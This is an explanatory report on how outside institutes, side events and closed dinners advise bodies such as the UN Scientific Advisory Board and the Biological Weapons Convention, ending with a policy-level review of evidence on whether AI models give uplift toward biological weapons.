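# Outside research institutes as advisers to international bodies on AI and biotechnology risk

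## How outside institutes advise international bodies

Governments deal with many of the risks of biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) through international bodies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers the release of genetically modified organisms, among other things. The World Health Organization (WHO) issues guidance on public health, and the United Nations has begun to assess AI. These bodies are multilateral, meaning that several states set them up and states make the main decisions, often under a consensus rule that lets any one state block a text. A permanent staff, the secretariat, runs the meetings and drafts the papers. These bodies rely heavily on outside institutes for scientific advice. Outside institutes are universities, academies, research organisations and think tanks that do not belong to the body they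 advise.

International bodies turn to outside institutes because they have few scientists of their own. A secretariat may have only a handful of staff, who work mainly on procedure. Delegates rotate between postings, and one diplomat from a small mission may cover disarmament, health and trade at once. The science also moves on between meetings. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) points out that international assessments have traditionally taken five to seven years, whereas AI capabilities can shift within months. The UN MPTF Office, which manages pooled donor money for UN programmes, describes the UN's present use of science as "fragmented, siloed, and reactive". This description comes from a page arguing for a donor-funded programme, so it is not neutral, but it is also a UN office's criticism of its own organisation.

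In *The 'Third' UN*, Tatiana Carayannis and Thomas Weiss, who study the UN, use the term "Third UN" for scholars, think tanks, consultants and campaign groups, alongside the "First UN" of member states and the "Second UN" of international civil servants. The Third UN has no charter or membership list. According to Global Policy Journal's *Book Review* of their longer study, most of its successful partnerships are in and with Western states, and the network may look open from a distance but resemble a set of elite clubs up close.

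### The routes of advice

Outside specialists advise multilateral bodies in seven main ways, which differ considerably in what the public can later find out about each.

| Route | How it works | Usual public record |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment to an expert group | A body names specialists to assess a question, usually in a personal capacity | Names and final report; declarations of interests less often |
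| Written submission | An institute answers a call for evidence or comments on a draft | The text, where the secretariat posts it |
| Side event | An institute holds a talk or briefing next to an official meeting, with no formal standing in it | Title, date and speakers; seldom the discussion |
| Help with a working paper | Specialists supply analysis or wording for a document that a state submits to a meeting | The paper, under the state's name; often not the helper's |
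| Commissioned drafting | A secretariat asks an institute to write a study or brief | The text, usually with an acknowledgement |
| Fellowship or secondment | A specialist works inside a UN office for a time, sometimes at an institute's or funder's expense | Perhaps an announcement; rarely the person's tasks |
| Private convening | An institute invites diplomats, officials and scientists to a closed meeting | None, unless the organiser publishes a summary |

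An advisory route's influence has little to do with its visibility. A side event is listed in the conference programme but may change nothing. An institute that helps with a working paper can put its own wording before every delegation, even though the paper may carry only the name of the state that submitted it.

Appointment is the most formal route. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Appoints 14 Scientists to Prepare 2027 GSDR*, the scientists were appointed in September 2025 to write the UN's next *Global Sustainable Development Report*, under a rule that the group must represent a variety of disciplines and institutions and balance regions and sexes. Such rules cover membership more than procedure, and they vary even within one organisation. For *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018) interviewed 35 senior WHO staff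 and sorted the agency's committees by type. Formal regulations bind its expert panels and expert committees, while its strategic advisory groups and high-level commissions have no specific rules of procedure and need only broadly follow the same principles.

Ad hoc technical meetings rank below these. WHO does not intend them as a source of official recommendations, but their advice sometimes circulates as official WHO policy. Gopinathan and colleagues cite a technical meeting on diet and taxation whose report, published in 2016, included a widely promoted recommendation to tax sugary drinks. The tax may be a good idea, but a reader who thought the recommendation came from WHO's full guideline process would have overestimated how thoroughly it had been checked.

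### A standing channel: the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board

Most of these routes open for a single meeting or report, but the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which began work in August 2023, is permanent. Under its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), the board is to tell the Secretary-General and his senior managers about scientific breakthroughs and advise on subjects that the UN system does not yet address. It answers to the Secretary-General, not to the member states. Eight of its 15 members come from outside the UN and seven from within, according to the United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). A leaflet from the board lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li and the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof among the outside members; the internal members include the chief scientists of WHO and the UN Environment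 Programme.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board has 11 "network institutions", including the International Science Council, the InterAcademy Partnership and the Global Young Academy. They have more than 100,000 working scientists according to the leaflet, or over 200,000 according to the trust fund's page. The networks can join working groups, share the Board's reports and help with its yearly scan of emerging science. They were a source of experts for the Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026*, for which 192 scientists and technologists gave their views.

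The Board's main product is the science brief, a short paper for UN leaders. Board members set the priorities on the Secretary-General's advice, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications* page. Staff at the United Nations University (UNU) then review the literature, consult specialists and write the text, and the Secretary-General's office runs a risk review that includes peer review by the network institutions. UNU drafted nine briefs in 2025. United Nations University's *Supporting the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board* (2025) lists subjects including synthetic biology and the verification of frontier AI, meaning ways to check claims about the most advanced models. A brief on AI deception followed in March 2026. Because UNU is itself a UN body, outside scientists influence the briefs through consultation before the drafting and review after it, rather than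 by writing them.

The effect of the briefs is hard to judge. The United Nations progress report credits them with strengthening scientific knowledge in UN decision-making, but its indicators count briefs finished, experts consulted and contacts made, not decisions changed by a brief. The terms of reference also limit what outsiders can find out, because they require members and network institutions to keep the Board's discussions and documents confidential. Members must declare conflicts of interest, but the terms do not require the declarations to be published or network institutions to make them.

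### Three accounts of expert advice

Why would a state, which has interests of its own, let a group of scientists tell it what to want? The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known answer. In Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, he described "epistemic communities": networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Their members share four things:

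- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and hence about which policies would lead to which results;
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at a set of problems in the belief that human welfare will benefit.

Specialists gain influence over governments when governments are uncertain. States often cannot reach their goals without knowing what other states will do, and on questions such as damage to the ozone layer they can only partly estimate the effects of their own choices. Officials therefore want an account of how the process works and what would follow from each course of action. That account is an interpretation, rather than a guess or raw data, and it reflects the specialists' wider outlook. Specialists may tell a government outright where its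 interests lie, or they may point out certain features of a problem and leave officials to work out the rest. If some of them then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, the group's influence can outlast the uncertainty that created it.

Haas recognised limits to experts' influence. The distribution of power among states restricts what any network can achieve, and one study in his collection, by John Ikenberry on the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement counted only in areas at some distance from political struggle. Influence is also hard to prove, because a state that took advice might have acted the same way without it. Haas's contributors tried to address this by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. Much of the later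 work has been less careful. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on the concept had kept narrowly to groups of scientists and to single cases, which offer little to compare.

In Haas's account, a shared cause helps make a group of experts effective. Roger Pielke, a political scientist at the University of Colorado when he wrote *The Honest Broker*, was more concerned with what experts owe their audience when they have a cause. He distinguished four roles. A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred option. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or widen the range of options. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares this last role to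 a travel website, which shows customers where they could go without telling them where they should.

Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy. He objects to the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. In the closing chapter of the 2007 book, he warned that this habit makes science another weapon in existing political fights. He recommends that a legitimate committee act as the honest broker, because one person rarely knows enough or is unbiased enough to do it. By his own account, committees can fail too. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, he accused the UN's climate panel, itself a very large committee, of stealth advocacy.

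The distinction is harder to apply to warnings of catastrophe. Pielke grants that the right role for an expert depends on context, and that an approaching tornado calls for a different role than a debate over abortion law. Everyone facing a tornado wants to survive, and if the facts show that the cellar is the safest place, nobody needs a list of options. Scientists who warn of an engineered pandemic or an uncontrollable AI system are likely to think their situation resembles the tornado. A government that expects to lose an industry or a research programme to the proposed remedy may see an ordinary political dispute and want to hear the alternatives.

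*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines which advice its recipients use, starting from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The advice is useful only if it is salient, meaning that it bears on a choice the official faces and arrives in time to affect it. If a second scientist disagrees, the official has to decide whom to believe. That decision depends on credibility, the perception that information meets scientific standards. Officials can seldom check the science themselves, so they judge by proxies such as the reputation of the people and organisations involved. If a second official joins from a country with other concerns, it also matters who chose the questions and whose views counted. These affect the advice's legitimacy, the perception that the process was unbiased and fair.

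Cash and colleagues argued that advice must be sufficiently relevant, credible and legitimate to several audiences at once, and that it can fail if it falls short on any one of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, who largely ignored it. In the early years of the UN climate panel, participants from developing countries began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Involving officials early makes a study more relevant but can make the science look political, while excluding them to protect the science can leave the study focused on the wrong questions.

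The framework came out of research on water management, farming, El Niño forecasts and fisheries, so applying it to weapons treaties or AI is an extrapolation. It also measures perceptions, and an audience can find bad advice credible. Gopinathan and colleagues partly addressed this in their WHO study by replacing "credibility" with "quality", reasoning that some standards hold whatever the audience thinks. An international assessment of agricultural science that ran from 2005 to 2008 shows a further limit. Over 400 experts took part, and their reports favoured agroecology and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final text. Velasco and colleagues, who work for the UN and its university, attribute the rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions. If they are right, better procedures would not have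 been enough, which is closer to Haas's point about power than to anything in Cash.

### Influence, dependence and agenda capture

An adviser has influence when it leads a body to do or discuss something that the body otherwise would not. Influence in this sense is neither good nor bad, and advice without it would have little point. Persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that others can examine and reject.

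An institute is dependent if it could not carry on without one funder or host, and a multilateral body is dependent if it could not do its work without one institute. The usual cause in both cases is money. Velasco and colleagues contrast the UN's committee on atomic radiation with the climate panel. The committee draws on the regular UN budget and is stable but limited in scale, while the panel can operate on a larger scale but relies on voluntary donors. Dependence gives the stronger party leverage, but it does not show that the party has used that leverage.

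Agenda capture occurs when a body comes to follow the priorities of an adviser, or of the adviser's funder, instead of its members' priorities or the evidence. The idea comes from the study of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the agency that regulates it to its own ends. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define this as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, can do the same. In their view, anyone claiming capture must state what the public interest required in terms that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the interested party intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

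Few accusations of capture meet that standard. Carpenter and Moss dispute a frequently cited piece of evidence, an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new federal railroad commission would come round to the railroads' view. The letter proves only that Olney expected capture, though scholars have long quoted it as proof that capture occurred. Showing that an interest group gained from a decision is not enough either, since good policy also benefits somebody. Capture also varies in degree. When it is weak, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, so the sensible response is to reduce the influence and keep the agency. Similarly, an international body whose agenda leans somewhat toward its advisers may still be far better off than one with no advisers.

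Multilateral bodies seldom regulate companies, and most of their advisers are not companies. *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture* (Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to their situation because it deals with capture through science. Officials lack data and the time to analyse it, so lobbyists who supply data and analysis gain access in return. The paper uses five European cases to rank lobbying strategies by ambition. At the lowest level, lobbyists dispute the evidence or the methods behind it, as in the fight over neonicotinoid pesticides. At a higher level, they try to influence the institutions that give scientific advice, as in the drafting of European ethics guidelines for AI. At the highest, they try to change how people judge whether regulation is desirable at all. Two of its five authors work for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against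 corporate lobbying. The paper set out to study instances of capture, so it is good evidence of how capture through science can work but does not show how common it is.

The paper also discusses "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's worldview because the industry has convinced them, without a bribe or job offer. But if convincing an official amounts to capture, every successful argument is suspect, including those of scientists who are right. Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* addresses this problem by looking at what persuaded the regulators. According to a summary in the online magazine ProMarket, regulators tend to side with people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. None of these is a reason to believe what someone says. An institute with eminent scientists, a famous university's name and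 years of friendly dinners with diplomats has all three advantages, whether or not its advice is sound.

### Signs that separate capture from persuasion

Motives are hard to observe, so a judgement has to rest on traces that an outsider could find. Four are worth looking for.

*Undisclosed interests.* The WHO staff whom Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed said that a fully independent committee needs autonomy from whoever convenes or funds it, from its members' employers, and from those who receive its advice. Very few experts on a narrow technical subject are that independent. A declaration of interests, in which experts state the jobs, funding and connections that could bias them, lets the audience take those ties into account. A tie that emerges only after the decision is a worse sign than a much larger one that everybody knew about. The same applies to aims. An institute can openly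 advocate a treaty amendment, but if it presents the amendment as a neutral scientific finding, it is what Pielke calls a stealth advocate, even if nobody paid it.

An international body may be following a donor's priorities if it takes up a subject soon after the donor does and drops it when the money ends. But donors and international bodies read the same scientific news, so the order of events and the body's earlier plans also matter. The Quebec Research Fund, for example, is a donor to the Scientific Advisory Board, and one of the board's targets for 2025 was two briefings for French-speaking UN country teams. The fund may have asked for them, but French is also a working language of the UN and such briefings are useful in any case, so the match proves little by itself. A meeting described in the same United Nations report deserves more attention. The Secretary-General's office met a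 private-sector partner, unnamed in the report, to review results and "align upcoming priorities". That could mean routine project management or a say in the choice of topics, and outsiders can't tell which without the partner's name and a note of what changed.

Advice leaves out dissent when people with relevant knowledge disagreed but were not heard or not answered. An objection alone does not show this, because opponents of a finding will play up disagreement to discredit it, as Cash and colleagues note. The pesticide case in Saltelli and colleagues is about attacks of that kind. A body may reasonably keep a company with a stake in the outcome off its expert group. It is harder to defend a group drawn entirely from one school of thought, or a summary that omits an objection included in the full report.

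A claim of capture requires a standard for the public interest, and Carpenter, again in ProMarket, suggests using the purpose that the legislature wrote into the law. For a multilateral body, the nearest equivalent is its mandate, together with what its members have since requested. If states request help with disease surveillance or access to vaccines and the meeting time goes to an adviser's preferred subject, that subject has displaced their requests. This is sometimes justified, because states can be slow to see a new danger, and an adviser who only answered their questions could never warn them of one. It therefore matters whether the states heard the case for the new subject and took it up themselves, or found it already on the agenda.

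None of these four signs alone would satisfy Carpenter and Moss, who also require evidence of intent and effect. Several signs occurring in the right order would come much closer. All four are easiest to find when advice is documented. If there are no signs from a closed meeting or a secondment, that may only be because nobody kept records.

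## The Biological Weapons Convention and its outside experts

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in 1975. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the membership to 189 states, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The members hold a review conference about every five years, with shorter meetings in between. They have no agreed way to check compliance, whereas the treaty on chemical weapons has a permanent organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors. Negotiators began work in the 1990s on a protocol to strengthen the biological treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States indicated that it could not agree to anything they might produce.

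Many commentators call the Convention weak for these reasons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, partly disagrees. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), he gave the treaty a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many had feared. The treaty also names no particular technologies, so it has stayed applicable through fifty years of change in biology. But someone has to work out how such a general ban applies to each new technique, and the Convention has no scientific body of its own to do this.

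### Four posts and a consensus rule

The Convention's secretariat is the Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. It was created in 2006 with three regular posts, and the review conference added a fourth in 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the Convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The fourth post and extra meeting days have since increased costs. Even so, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current negotiations, complained in December 2025 that the budget "still mirrors a 20th century view of biological warfare". CBW Events reported estimates that the first phase of the reforms under discussion would cost two to three times the current budget.

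Much of the rest depends on donors. UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation* describes how the unit seeks money from states for tasks such as preparing the next review conference and helping African members apply the treaty at home. In August 2026, 33 experts from developing countries could attend the talks in Geneva because Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the European Union paid for a sponsorship programme.

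The members decide by consensus, and they need consensus even to keep the support unit. Klein, Hobson and Sundaram (2023), in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, summarised a workshop at Cambridge of 19 specialists who had seen this rule in practice. When negotiators cannot agree on a passage, they either delete it or defer it to a later meeting. The most important disagreements are therefore missing from the published record because they were too divisive to settle, while deferred passages give the next meeting a longer agenda than it can complete.

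Decisions at the annual meetings require consensus, so a single member can block them. Russia disputes the terms on which observers may take part, and without agreement on that point the members cannot adopt rules of procedure. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 they therefore took only the formal decisions needed to continue the schedule of meetings. In December 2025 the chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were planned for 20 minutes but lasted 90, and then closed it the same day. None of the dozen or so delegations that took the floor explicitly supported Russia.

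Scientific review has not worked much better. The treaty requires each review conference to consider relevant new science, which in practice has meant a brief look every five years. Many members accept that this is too slow. Delegations cannot easily make up for it themselves, because some have only one person available for most of a session.

### What outsiders supply

University researchers, campaign groups and academies do some of the work that a scientific body would do elsewhere. They brief delegates, hold side events, make statements and help states with working papers. The August 2025 session opened with a video message from Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, speaking as a member of The Elders, a group of retired leaders. She pointed to the Convention's lack of "dedicated technical capacity". The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The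 BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) that non-governmental groups can translate technical developments into terms that delegations can act on, and can help small delegations take part. The Initiative is such a group and so is arguing for its own usefulness, but the need it describes is real.

Guthrie makes the most regular outside contribution. He has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006 for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental organisations, and usually publishes overnight so that delegates can read his report the next morning. The official report of a session may record little more than its dates, officers and documents, whereas Guthrie records who objected to which paragraph, what the chair said in exasperation and what diplomats muttered in the corridor. He separates his personal reflections from his reporting, as Pielke asks of experts who also have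 opinions. The UN streams the public sessions, but negotiators do much of the hard bargaining in closed groups, and the public depends heavily on Guthrie for accounts of those.

Two larger organisations have also contributed. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, so it is outside the Convention but part of the same system as the support unit. It runs an advanced course on the Convention, keeps a database of the national laws that put the treaty into effect and publishes technical briefs on new technologies. It also hosts discussions, including a 2025 webinar where Meyer explained his "rolling text", an early draft that did not yet cover every part of the reforms. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports on meetings about subjects ranging from scientific advice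 to practical tools.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, produced the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021 with Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The guidelines are a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct, and states later negotiated over how to refer to them. At the 2022 review conference, the United States argued for endorsing them. In December 2025 it could no longer accept a paragraph that endorsed them without mentioning any others, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference altogether. China, which had wanted "endorse", said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go, while Iran suggested "take note". The academies had supplied expert wording acceptable to American and Chinese scientists, and the guidelines had not changed in those four years, but their place in the negotiated text came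 to depend on American policy.

The International Science Council, a federation of academies and scientific unions, came into contact with this field through a 2021 workshop. The organisers later reported that the Council wanted to better understand global catastrophic risks (risks of very large harm across much of the world), but expressing interest is very different from advising the Convention.

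### A side event and a dinner

On 6 December 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a side event for delegates at the Palais des Nations during the Convention's annual meeting. According to the institute's programme, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017), the chair was Piers Millett, who later worked on DNA synthesis screening. Two of the three speakers were his colleagues at the institute. Andrew Snyder-Beattie spoke on "Existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity", and Anders Sandberg on a "risk pipeline" for predicting the most dangerous actors. Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presented 20 emerging issues in biological engineering.

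Sundaram's survey of emerging techniques was close to the scientific review that members are meant to carry out under the Convention. Snyder-Beattie's talk was more demanding for its audience. He and Millett published an article with the same title that year, in which they argued that spending to reduce even a very small risk of human extinction could be good value if the lives of future generations are counted. That conclusion depends partly on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and diplomats with instructions about export licences or vaccine access may not share it. The organisers did state their priorities in the programme, where anyone could see and dispute them. The programme does not record who attended or whether anyone changed their position.

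The second occasion was private and came in November 2021, when the Oxford institute's biosecurity researchers were in Geneva for the annual meeting. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a new organisation that wanted the UN system to give more attention to existential risk, arranged lunches and dinners for them. At one dinner they met senior members of important national delegations and international organisations. In a review of its first year, the Simon Institute put the cost of that dinner at $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and said that an unnamed biosecurity grantmaker would have paid about $50,000 for it.

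The second figure is roughly seven or eight times the first, and about a third of all the money the Simon Institute received in its first year. It is what one funder, who shared the organisers' aims, later said the dinner was worth, rather than a return on investment. People often name higher prices when they do not have to pay them. Even if the grantmaker meant the figure exactly, it reflects the evening's value to people trying to reach diplomats. The diplomats might have valued it very differently, and nobody reported asking them.

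The benefits the Simon Institute described also went mainly to the researchers. They gained an inside view of diplomacy, heard "insider information and personal opinion", and made contacts that proved useful in other projects. The institute believed it had successfully framed existential risks for its guests, but it did not identify any change in a delegation's position or any wording that entered a document. It called its estimates of its own impact "at best, educated guesses". A dinner can be worth $50,000 to a funder without affecting a treaty, and outsiders could not trace any effect it did have, because nobody published the guest list or a summary of the conversation.

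A few months earlier, the Simon Institute had brought Sundaram to Geneva for a public talk on catastrophic biological risks, held alongside the Convention's meeting of experts. The support unit welcomed the attention to the subject, but few people came, partly because of pandemic restrictions. The senior audience was at the closed dinner. Kwak's argument about cultural capture, that officials tend to side with people in their own social circle, gives some reason to worry about this difference, but it does not show that these officials were swayed.

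Participants at the Cambridge workshop had doubts about such events. They advised researchers to work with officials steadily over time rather than concentrate on "headline events", where delegations are busy and have largely settled their positions beforehand. They also admitted that officials mostly meet outsiders they already know, so a small group of "usual suspects" may end up shaping policy. The workshop also drew on a small field. Sundaram, who had spoken in 2017 and 2021, co-wrote its report, and Guthrie took part.

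### Designing a scientific adviser by consensus

The 2022 review conference gave outside experts an opportunity they had wanted for years when it decided to work towards a permanent mechanism to assess science and technology and advise the members. It created a Working Group to recommend how to do this. Negotiators had removed more and more detail from the proposal in the conference's final week to keep everyone's support, so most of the mechanism still had to be designed. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group's recommendations go to the next review conference, or to a special conference if states request one earlier.

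The conference also ordered work on a second mechanism, to support international cooperation and assistance. Many developing countries care more about this one, because the treaty promises them access to biology for peaceful purposes in return for giving up biological weapons. The two mechanisms have become politically linked, and neither is likely to pass without the other. Even an excellent plan for a scientific advisory body therefore has to wait while diplomats settle who pays for laboratory training and whether a state may refuse an export licence.

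To review the science, states first considered either a committee with limited membership or a forum open to experts from every member state. By 2025 most delegations that stated a preference accepted a combination of the two. A Review Group of all member states would discuss the science, and a smaller Reporting Committee of specialists, serving in a personal capacity, would do much of the detailed work.

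In December 2024 the design seemed close to adoption. Supporters wanted a special conference in 2025 to establish both mechanisms, and the chair had circulated a draft decision. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia interpreted the Working Group's mandate in a way that ruled out this plan. Thirty-nine states sponsored a paper arguing the opposite, but their numbers did not help because a special conference would also have needed consensus to decide anything. Better advice about biology could not have saved the plan, since the dispute was not about science.

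Delegates at the December 2025 session went through a 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and ran out of time on page 21, with about half the text agreed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, had warned that failure would probably delay any reform until at least 2028. Meyer tried to limit obstruction by refusing any amendment that only one delegation supported. Russia spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie thought Russia might have seriously wanted to improve the text or might have been using up the time, and that an observer in the room could not tell which. Russia had also submitted its own papers on how the scientific mechanism should work, so it is hard to describe the country simply as an opponent.

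One exchange that week did depend on expertise. Iran argued that new biological techniques with a significant chemical side should fall outside the Convention, because the chemical weapons treaty covers them. Guthrie pointed out in his report that if members of the chemical treaty reasoned the same way about techniques with a biological side, neither treaty would cover work that combined the two. A standing scientific committee could have raised this objection with every delegation at once, but there was none, so the objection reached them through a newsletter.

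#### Who sits on it, and who can start work

Delegates spent much of the February 2026 session discussing membership and settled on a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people. Under the procedure that gained support, states would nominate candidates, the mechanism's chair would draw up a list after consulting them, and the review conference would approve the list as a package. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) identified a circular problem in this plan. The chair has to be in office before the conference to prepare the list, but only the conference can create the mechanism the chair would lead.

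Delegates also disagreed about who should replace an expert who leaves early. Many delegations wanted the chair to choose, because a seat begins to look like the nominating state's property if that state sends the replacement. In August, delegates agreed that the members would decide on replacements at an informal meeting, which avoids the cost of a formal one. Many states wanted the text to require fair representation of regions and of women and men, but the United States wanted no reference to either. This dispute concerns what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. If a committee is drawn mostly from rich countries, other members might have little reason to trust its reports, even if the reports are excellent.

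A committee of 25 cannot include a specialist in every branch of biology, let alone in machine learning. Temporary working groups would let it bring in others for particular questions, as the science board of the chemical weapons organisation regularly does. In February, delegations could not agree on who would authorise these groups. Some favoured a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline, and others disputed the role of the annual meeting. In August they agreed that temporary groups "may be established for a specific time". This wording could allow outside institutes to contribute, but its value depends on whether one state will be able to stop a group from forming, and the chair had set aside the question of consensus.

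The August session also settled that the Review Group would report to the members every year and that the review conference would receive a compilation every five years. Declarations of interests were harder to settle. Everyone accepted that experts should declare conflicts, but delegates asked what would happen to an expert who failed to, and whether the state that had nominated the person would share the blame. Some feared a rule with no penalty would be ineffective. Guthrie, who has made such declarations as an adviser, answered that experts take them seriously because a false one can damage their reputation and future funding. That is plausible for a university scientist, but less so for someone whose career depends on the government that nominated them.

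Much of this debate took place among people who had never used a scientific advisory body. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had put considerable effort into teaching diplomats how such bodies work. By February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still in the room. The rest had moved to other posts. Some delegates seemed to think that officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials then act. Guthrie replied that the wording of the question can shape the answer, and that experts may know things that the officials did not think to ask about. Because diplomats change posts, organisations need steady funding to repeat these briefings for each new group.

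#### The state of the talks in December 2026

The support unit calculated that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal talks, by the end of the August session, up from about 75 per cent in February. This figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement, because the chair had postponed the most divisive subjects, including the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting and economic sanctions, and a few unsettled sentences can block everything else. Delegates had also approved each paragraph only provisionally, and no state has to honour its earlier agreement if the whole document fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

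Some defenders of the consensus rule regard it as the basis of multilateral cooperation, and a small state may value it as protection against larger ones. But the rule had already ended one attempt to strengthen the Convention in 2001, when the United States was the reluctant state. Guthrie reported that a few delegates had begun to wonder about another forum. He suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and could accommodate scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The Protocol contains no promise of peaceful cooperation, so states could create an advisory body under it without balancing that body against a second mechanism.

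The tenth and last session of the Working Group opened on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the Convention still lacked a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and a means of verification (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The annual meeting, from 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. If the Working Group adopts its report, that conference will still have to approve the mechanism, again by consensus.

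### What delegates heard about AI

Artificial intelligence has become one of the main arguments for moving faster. Opening the August session, Meyer cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. In November, Khotcholava (2026) wrote in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by UNIDIR, that biological threats now include AI-enabled risks as well as attacks on agriculture and materiel, and that reforms must cover the full range. Guterres went further in December, saying that AI and other new technologies make the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain. He spoke of "a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

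These warnings combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI might help people with little training do things they otherwise could not, which could increase the number of dangerous people. The second, which was the point of Meyer's example, is that AI might extend what skilled scientists can design. That could make a small number of capable people, or a state programme, more dangerous. The two claims also call for different responses, since controls on public chatbots mainly affect novices, while the risk from a government's own laboratories would have to be addressed through verification.

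The best direct test of the claim about novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It gave 153 novices a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it, and the difference was not significant. With so few people finishing in either group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A later analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty ran from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

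Practical skill remained a serious obstacle to making biological weapons with the AI models of 2025, so delegates who had heard only that AI puts such weapons within anyone's reach would have been misinformed. The trial's findings do not cover the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treated that model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers help with chemical or biological weapons of known kinds. In November Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

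Anthropic's judgements and the trial do not contradict each other. Hong and colleagues measured what ordinary people achieved in the laboratory with older systems, while Anthropic was deciding what precautions a newer system needed. A company may sensibly take precautions before anyone has proved the danger. Anthropic's findings deserve weight because it can test its model more closely than outsiders can, but it was assessing its own product, so delegates would have reason to want someone else to check the findings.

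Khotcholava's point holds up well against this evidence, partly because it is modest. Khotcholava included AI among the risks that a treaty must cover without claiming that AI had already transformed them. But such a modest point does little to help a delegate decide how much attention AI deserves compared with, say, poor disease surveillance. Guterres's statement is harder to assess because he grouped AI with other advances in biotechnology and did not say whose access had become easier. It goes beyond what the trial found if it is read as a claim about novices using the chatbots of mid-2025, but the developer's own decision to apply stricter precautions supports it as a warning about where the technology is heading.

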